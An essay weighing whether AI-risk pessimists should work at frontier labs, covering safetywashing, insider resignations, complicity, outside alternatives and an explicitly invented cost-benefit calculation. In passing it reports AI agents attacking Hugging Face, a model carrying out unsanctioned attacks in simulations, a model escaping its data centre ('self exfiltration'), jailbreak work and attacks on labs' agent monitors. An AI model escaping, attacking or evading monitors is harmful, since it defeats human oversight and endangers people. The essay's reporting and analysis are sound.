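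The order may also change soon. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to get a growing share of their models' value from automating their own research rather than selling access to customers. Filters would then matter less to a lab's speed and security would matter more, especially if a government allowed automated research only at labs that had reached SL5. In that case, the engineers who got a lab to SL5 would be removing the last obstacle to automated research, the work pessimists fear most.

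## Whether these jobs make the companies look safer than they are

A job that doesn't speed up AI can still do harm if it makes people trust the company more than they should. Suppose a respected researcher who has warned about AI for years joins a frontier lab. Younger engineers with the same worries decide the lab must be careful and apply to work there. A legislator hears that serious people are working on the problem and moves on to other issues. Customers and voters worry a little less. The company now faces less pressure to accept limits, although its models are no safer than before.

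Critics call it safetywashing when a job makes a company look safer than it is. For this to happen, people have to notice the hire, take it as a sign that the company is careful, act differently because of it, and be wrong about the company. Pessimists about alignment will readily grant that people are wrong, because they think no lab can control what it is trying to build. There is little evidence for the other three conditions.

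### What a hire reveals about the company

Let O₀ be an observer's odds that a company is careful. After learning that a worried expert has joined, the observer should change the odds to

O₁ = O₀ × P(joins | careful) / P(joins | careless)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be careful as not. If an expert is three times as likely to join a careful company, seeing the expert join raises the observer's estimate that this one is careful from 50% to 75%. If the expert would have joined either way, the estimate stays at 50%.

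Someone who takes a security job because 80,000 Hours thinks the work is good even at an irresponsible company would have joined whether or not the company was careful. An outsider who doesn't know this may still go from 50% to 75% confidence that the company is careful. If ten such engineers join and the outsider counts each as separate evidence, that confidence rises to near certainty. But all ten accepted the same argument about security work, and none was vouching for the employer.

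### Recruits, lawmakers and the public

The best evidence is about whether a reputation for safety attracts recruits. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. He had been training models at OpenAI, so his move mostly shifted talent between labs rather than adding to it. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin describes a more worrying group, dozens of people who he says make models stronger at Anthropic but would refuse to do so at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

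Samin is a hostile critic and gives no source for the number, but such people exist. One Anthropic researcher has written that a moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course, but that working on capabilities at Anthropic is still probably good because the company should have more influence. Another person, who hoped to do security work there, listed reasons the company had seemed trustworthy, including a few approving tweets from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the arrival of former MIRI researchers, and the story that OpenAI's most safety-conscious staff had founded it. The applicant later wondered whether these were silly things to base an opinion on.

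For lawmakers, the most relevant experiments come from environmental policy. In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* explains why this suits companies. If they all adopt the same shallow measures, none is at a disadvantage and all are shielded from political pressure.

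If AI is similar, a single hire does little to make a company look safer, and the safety frameworks that most big labs have published do more. The governance staff who write and run those frameworks would then bear most of the blame for any false reassurance. But people may react differently to a danger of extinction than to pollution, and the experiments tested company programmes, not the reputations of employees.

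In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that lab employees who would prefer a ban on human-level AI should say so publicly. An advocate of a ban agreed in the comments, adding that several elected officials had noticed that lab staff talk about risk but don't ask anyone to stop them. On this account, insiders who talk about danger still reassure people if they don't call for a stop.

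A Google DeepMind safety researcher disagreed, because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton already say these things and many safety staff sincerely oppose a ban. The researcher would have been shocked if even 50 lab employees had called for a shutdown. The July 2026 statement on pacing AI drew many more names, but it didn't call for a shutdown. The researcher also doubted that a mass resignation would remove the reassurance, because companies could present ordinary work on making models follow instructions as alignment research, and few policymakers would know the difference. If that's right, one worried person who joins a company adds very little false trust, because the company can produce it without them.

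Evidence about the public is weakest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices. Someone can dislike data centres because of electricity prices and still believe that Anthropic's safety team has everything under control.

### Which of these jobs the public sees

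Most security engineers are unknown outside the company. Their work also gives little reason to think the model itself is safe, since a company can secure a dangerous model. They improve the company's reputation mainly when it announces that it has met some security standard.

Capability testers are more visible because labs publish their results. When a company announces that a model hasn't reached a dangerous threshold, readers believe it partly because of the testers' reputation. An alarming result makes the company look less safe, so a tester's effect on trust depends on what the tests find and whether the company publishes it.

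A policy lead speaks for the company, and so does a head of preparedness, who runs testing for catastrophic risks. Legislators who meet these people may trust the company because its staff are obviously sincere. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, thinks companies try to keep worried staff because it is "good business to be seen caring". He offers no evidence of executives' motives, but a company would benefit from such staff even if its motives were good.

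Misuse prevention differs from the other jobs because customers see the filters directly. Someone whose chatbot refuses a question about germs may conclude that the company has AI under control. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, without the filters used on its public models, so a chatbot's refusal is no evidence about whether the company controls the systems a pessimist fears most.

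Journalists can also confuse the two dangers. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, NDTV gave him a broader title in its headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. If readers think the people who build safeguards are responsible for AI safety as a whole, good safeguards will reassure them about misalignment too.

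Filters don't make a company look safer to everyone. The discussion of *Public facing censorship is safety theater* includes a warning that some people see AI safety as a way to automate partisan censorship. That view could make people less willing to listen to anyone who talks about AI safety, including those who want a halt.

### Joining and saying that it may end in catastrophe

An employee can try to prevent false trust by saying publicly how far they endorse the company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this when he left the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in November 2025, to help decide what character and values its model Claude should have. He wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could well be the company that does it. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence,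 and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

He still accepted that his choice was some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because he felt more comfortable joining it than some of its competitors. But he didn't endorse everything it had done or said. He expected to worry more about misalignment than most of his new colleagues, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He didn't intend to defend the company, or to speak up every time he disagreed with it.

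Anyone who reads all this should come away more worried about AI and thinking slightly better of Anthropic than of its rivals. Carlsmith seems to believe both things himself, so the hire doesn't create false trust among those readers. Most people won't read it, though, and "Well-known worrier joins Anthropic" is easier to pass on than several pages of qualifications. Even among those who did read it, one person complained that the passages in bold gave a very different picture from the rest.

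Candour can also improve a company's reputation. An observer may think that a lab that hires someone so critical and lets them publish must be unusually honest. This may well be true of Anthropic, but honesty about a danger doesn't reduce it. A pessimist who joins should therefore say not only how worried they are but also what they want governments to do. A legislator can admire a company's openness and still do nothing, but is less likely to misread an employee who asks for a law that would stop the company.

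Carlsmith supports the right kind of worldwide prohibition on superintelligence until people know far better how to build it safely. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for one, he said he wanted to think more about the statement's condition that the ban be lifted only with public support, and that he might still sign.

### The Coxon resignation and those who stayed

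Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, the public had been hearing a milder version of what insiders believed, as critics of these jobs suspect.

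He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic, his employer, compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure of the race to make it cut corners. He also said he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks wrote that a catastrophe could come in the next few years. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

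These replies suggest that insiders can make a warning more credible. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Sharma's in February had about one million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks Hubinger's quick agreement helped show how serious the matter was. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, but that is much harder when its own head of alignment research agrees with him.

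The post's reach is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hugging Face attack had frightened people over the summer and many were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg also points to research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Leike and Sharma might have reached as many people if they had resigned in September 2026.

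Others drew the opposite lesson from the replies. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was appalled that employees would describe such a danger and keep building it. Some critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or get regulation that suits them. An observer could also reason that Hubinger would leave if he really expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction, so the danger must be tolerable.

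According to Nolan, Marks instead said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay as two responses to the same problem, since each company believes that if it stopped alone, the least worried company would take the lead. An employee can therefore be truly afraid and still stay, though a busy legislator may not follow that reasoning.

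Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Coxon was sincere but trusts insiders' forecasts less because they are insiders. He thinks lab staff, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks serious cyberattacks and biological disasters are likely enough to discuss.

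On balance, the evidence suggests that people who stay and speak make warnings more credible. The public reaction to Hubinger and Marks was mostly alarm or anger, and few people seem to have found them reassuring. But this evidence covers only staff who speak as plainly as they did. The much larger number who stay and say nothing may still make the companies look safer than they are.

Critics such as the journalist Taylor Lorenz also complained that Coxon gave no specific examples of negligence. Somebody who tests models or protects their weights would have more evidence to offer a regulator, such as a failed test or a security rule that the company had quietly relaxed. But much of that evidence would be confidential, so the employee would have to report it through a legally protected channel instead of a viral post.

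### What makes it harder to speak and to judge

Now that OpenAI has dropped its old exit agreements, ordinary media rules may matter more. The Google DeepMind researcher said that large companies let employees give interviews only if they trust them not to produce embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee can get a frightening idea approved by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre.

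The researcher expected someone who broke these rules to lose permission to speak to the media, and thought that only repeated defiance might get them fired. He considered this normal for a big company and worth accepting for influence inside it. The advocate of a ban replied that a lab is using its researchers to mislead the public if it won't let them mention in passing that the race should stop, and that they should then resign and give that as the reason. Leahy and Gabe are stricter, and argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

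Carlsmith negotiated his publishing terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise publish freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Anyone well known enough to be hired for their reputation can ask for the same terms. A junior analyst probably can't, but fewer people would take their silence as a sign that the company is safe.

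Formal rules are only part of the problem. One researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, often without anything definite to be afraid of, even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI.

Company shares give employees another reason to stay quiet. Even Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, still holds some in OpenAI. When Carlsmith joined, a reader argued that anyone who helps assess a company's risks should make sure they won't lose a fortune if the answer is "stop". Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. His reasons were that he could give much of the money away and that he valued the security it would bring him and his family.

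Another Anthropic employee, who had considered irrevocably committing all of their shares to charity, said the shares hardly affected their decisions. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee was more worried about other pressures, such as having a secure and prestigious job and enjoying knowing things outsiders don't. Giving up the shares wouldn't reduce those pressures, but it would make a warning easier to believe, as it did with Coxon's.

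Colleagues can change what a person believes as well as what that person dares to say. Coxon described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing on. Someone who hears every day that a rival is about to win may come to believe a halt is impossible and stop working toward one. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so he and others can compare his later views with them.

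### Complicity

Even if a job misleads nobody, taking it might make someone a party to what the company does. In an example Bernard Williams published in 1973, a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist who opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone keener, who will advance the research faster. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation.

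The marginal case for lab jobs resembles the case for hiring George. The comparison best fits people who train models, because George would do the objectionable research himself. A security engineer or an enforcement analyst does work that would be good in isolation, but does it for an organisation whose main project they think is wrong.

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) deals with people whose individual contributions hardly affect the outcome. Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally did his part in what they did together. On this view, "the lab would have carried on without me" is no defence. An engineer might answer that they intend only to keep the weights from thieves, and would do so just as gladly if the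 company stopped training new models. That answer is fair if true, but the employer decides how the protected computers are used.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. How much someone is to blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they knew, how much they contributed and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. But they also think being complicit can be the right choice if enough good depends on it. One of their cases is the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where some of those responsible for the killing took control and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in protest. Other aid workers stayed, which kept refugees alive but also helped the killers.

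By these standards, a pessimist who joins a company expecting it to help cause a catastrophe has less excuse than a colleague who thinks it will probably succeed in making AI safe. To justify the job, the pessimist has to do more good or contribute less to the company's main project.

A policy lead who argues that the company should be free to continue shares its purpose most fully and is the hardest to defend. An engineer who builds filters may not share that purpose at all, but still helps sell the models. Securing model weights contributes little to building stronger models, unless the company needs that security to continue. The easiest to defend are a tester whose results reach the government whatever the executives want, and an employee who prepares the company to obey a halt, because both are working towards something that could stop the project.

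## Comparing a lab job with the same work done outside

Someone who wants to prevent theft or misuse without taking part in a lab's main project could do similar work for another employer. Each of the four kinds of work includes some tasks that outsiders do well and others that they can't do at all, so the usual assumption that weight security is the hardest to do from outside and policy the easiest is only half true.

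### Protecting weights from outside

The closest outside job to a lab security engineer's is at the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit that wrote the draft SL5 standard. Its core team leads about 100 technical specialists, including some of the labs' own security engineers. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, so an engineer on the core team can influence several labs.

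RAND does similar work. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that run trained models and have one-way data links. The designers think companies could build them today with proven technology. During a halt, companies would need such buildings to protect the models still in use.

Outsiders can't make a lab use any of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the present path labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. An outsider can write a rule requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, but only someone inside will notice when a manager gets an exemption. Even *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, which argues for spreading safety staff far beyond the labs, concedes that the systems for training and running models need security experts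 on site.

Some of the work is beyond any one lab, though. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights came eighth. Irregular employs three of the paper's authors and sells some of the services the agenda recommends, but a deterrence strategy is a job for governments.

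Standards written outside the labs may also end up in law. A July workshop programme from NIST, the US government's standards agency, lists separate talks on data centre security standards by the SL5 Task Force, RAND and the government's AI testing centre (NIST, 2026). An official who had to write security rules for a halt could start from one of these standards.

An engineer who wants to work on a lab's everyday defence, such as getting it to SL3, has to work there or for one of its contractors. But people outside the labs are already doing much of the work that labs put off, such as planning for SL5.

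### Misuse, where outsiders see least

Enforcement analysts would find it even harder to do their work outside, because only the company can read all the traffic on its service and close accounts. The essay on spreading safety staff concedes this, but its author, who has worked in cybersecurity for 15 years, points out that labs can't see everything. When customers use a model through Amazon's cloud service, for example, the lab may not see their requests, so Amazon or the customer's own security staff would have to catch any misuse.

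A filter engineer's job has a closer equivalent outside the company, which is testing for a government whether the filters can be broken. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable, can try the same methods on several companies' models. Unlike the engineer, they can't fix the weaknesses they find. They also don't entirely avoid speeding up AI development, since a company that repairs a weakness can release its model with more confidence.

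People who mainly want to save lives could instead use the time that filters gain to fix software, develop vaccines or watch for new diseases, none of which requires a job at an AI lab.

### Testing for a nonprofit or a government

METR is the obvious alternative to a lab for a capability tester. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. No employee of one lab could compare all four. METR has also attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, which is useful containment work.

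Donations fund METR, but it says AI companies have also given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop cooperating. METR's staff also aren't free to talk. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

The British government's testing institute, AISI, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. In September 2026, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A tester inside OpenAI would have needed the company's approval to publish that. AISI has also had to report unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own hacking tests, so testers at a government institute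 still need to contain the agents they test.

Money is a problem even for AISI, which has warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A lab can afford to run a model for much longer, so a tester there is less likely to miss something for lack of computing power.

The American centre has excellent access to models but very little money. It was recently renamed from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and its agreements allow classified testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

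But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials now report informally to the White House, and critics fear that the administration could alter or mute their findings to please the industry. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from the change.

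Either view could be right. A tester at CAISI is closer than anyone at METR to the people who could order a halt. But if those people ignore a frightening result, the public may never hear of it. Britain's AISI has less power over American companies than CAISI does, but more freedom to publish. For a pessimist who thinks governments will act only under public pressure, AISI or METR looks better.

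### Policy without a company's position to defend

Policy work is the easiest lab work to do outside a lab. Think tanks such as RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy employ people to write proposals and brief officials, and MIRI openly campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. A MIRI specialist can tell a senator that the labs should stop, while a lab's representative in the same meeting has to present the lab's position. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at labs often do useful work, but worries about this conflict of interest.

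The outsider knows less about unreleased models and about what executives would accept. That knowledge matters when a law depends on technical details, but not much when the question is whether governments should be able to stop a training run. Government jobs also come with an official line. In September 2026, an American civil servant would have had trouble promoting a pause because the treasury secretary had just ruled one out.

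Internal governance is different because nobody at a think tank can delay a launch when the safeguards aren't ready. The nearest outside job is auditing a company's compliance with its own rules, and there should be more of those jobs when Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. Until then, outsiders will mostly learn that a company has broken its rules too late to prevent it.

### An example with invented numbers

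The comparison has to weigh the access a lab job gives against the harm it does. A rough calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how little harm it takes to cancel the good.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments seriously attempt a halt, and that a security engineer at a lab raises the attempt's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points. The engineer's gain is

0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001

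or one in a million. Suppose also that an extra year before superhuman AI raises the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points. The engineer then cancels the gain by bringing superhuman AI forward by

0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.00005 years

which is about 26 minutes. An average machine-learning researcher would bring it forward by about an hour and a half, on the estimate that 80,000 Hours quotes. So the engineer does net good only by speeding up AI less than about 30% as much as that researcher.

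The 26 minutes is an average over possible outcomes. A 1 in 20,000 chance that the engineer's work brings superhuman AI forward by a year has the same expected harm as a certain 26-minute speedup.

The engineer doesn't need to know how likely alignment is to fail. Let F be that probability, p the chance of an attempted halt, e the engineer's effect on its success, y the value of an extra year and t the time lost, in years. If both effects count only when alignment fails, the job breaks even when

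F × p × e = F × y × t

F cancels from both sides, leaving t = p × e / y. Two people who put the chance of alignment failure at 30% and 99% should therefore agree on whether the job does net good if alignment fails, though they will disagree about how much the answer matters. F affects the result again if the calculation also includes what happens when alignment succeeds, such as faster progress bringing new medicines sooner.

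The result still depends on the chance of a halt. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the most time the engineer can acceptably lose falls from 26 minutes to less than three. But p and y aren't really independent, because anyone who thinks a halt is very unlikely should also think an extra year is worth less. If both are ten times smaller, the limit is 26 minutes again.

The engineer can also do harm by making the company look safer, if that makes an attempted halt less likely. If an attempt would succeed half the time, lowering the chance of one by two in a million, from 10% to 9.9998%, also cancels the whole gain. The two harms add up, so if the engineer also speeds up AI by 13 minutes, lowering the chance of an attempt by one in a million is enough to cancel the gain.

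### How much the guesses matter

This table leaves out the legitimation cost and changes the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Time that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 26 minutes |
| 1% chance of an attempted halt | 3 minutes |
| 50% chance of an attempted halt | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Worker's effect is 0.01 points | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| An extra year is worth 0.5 points | 1 hour 45 minutes |
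| An extra year is worth 5 points | 11 minutes |
| 50% chance, 0.01 points, and a year worth 0.5 points | Nearly 4 days |
| 1% chance, 0.0001 points, and a year worth 5 points | 6 seconds |

All of these inputs are guesses, including the one-half chance that an attempted halt succeeds. Forecasters could argue sensibly about whether governments will attempt a halt, but nobody has any evidence about whether one engineer changes a halt's chances by 0.01 points or 0.0001. The results range from six seconds to nearly four days, so the calculation can't show whether a typical lab job does good. It does show that an applicant shouldn't dismiss the harm as tiny, since the good is tiny too.

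An applicant can improve the guesses a little by asking whether the company would really hold a model back until this team finished its work. If it would, 26 minutes is very easy to exceed.

### The same calculation for alignment researchers

A critic of lab jobs considered an alignment researcher who raises a lab's chance of success from 20% to 20.01%. The critic calculated that the job does more harm than good if it lowers the outsiders' 80% chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points. If an extra year adds 2 points to the outsiders' chance, a fall of that size equals about 11 hours of lost time.

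The researcher's allowance of eleven hours is 25 times the engineer's 26 minutes. The researcher's assumed effect is ten times as large, and it is worth another ten times as much because it doesn't depend on governments attempting a halt. Together these would make the allowance 100 times as long, but the outsiders' high chance of success cuts that to a quarter.

The researcher's result depends heavily on how likely alignment is to succeed, both at the lab and outside it, while the engineer's doesn't depend on that at all. A pessimist can't use the 11-hour figure, because it assumes that somebody will probably solve alignment. A defender of alignment work at labs replied to the critic that such probabilities were possible but not realistic. The same objection is fair against the engineer's numbers, but anyone who makes it needs to offer better ones.

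### When the lab job does good but the outside job does more

Even if a lab job does net good, taking it means giving up the good the same person would have done in the best alternative. Suppose the engineer's work at the lab brings superhuman AI forward by 13 minutes and doesn't affect anyone's trust in the company. The harm from that speedup cancels half the gain, leaving a net benefit of 0.5 in a million.

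The SL5 Task Force offers the same engineer a job. Without access to a lab's systems, the engineer would raise a halt's chance of success by only 0.0007 points instead of 0.001. But if the outside job doesn't speed up AI, it keeps its full benefit of 0.7 in a million and is the better choice. It would stop being the better choice if it brought superhuman AI forward by more than about five minutes, perhaps by making SL5 so convenient that a government let a lab continue.

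The lab's higher pay could reverse this only if the outside job is empty for lack of money, because the engineer could then join the lab and donate enough to hire somebody else for it. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as short of people "across the board", especially in infrastructure, verification and hardware. If the task force can't find another engineer with the right skills, a donation won't replace the one who went to the lab.
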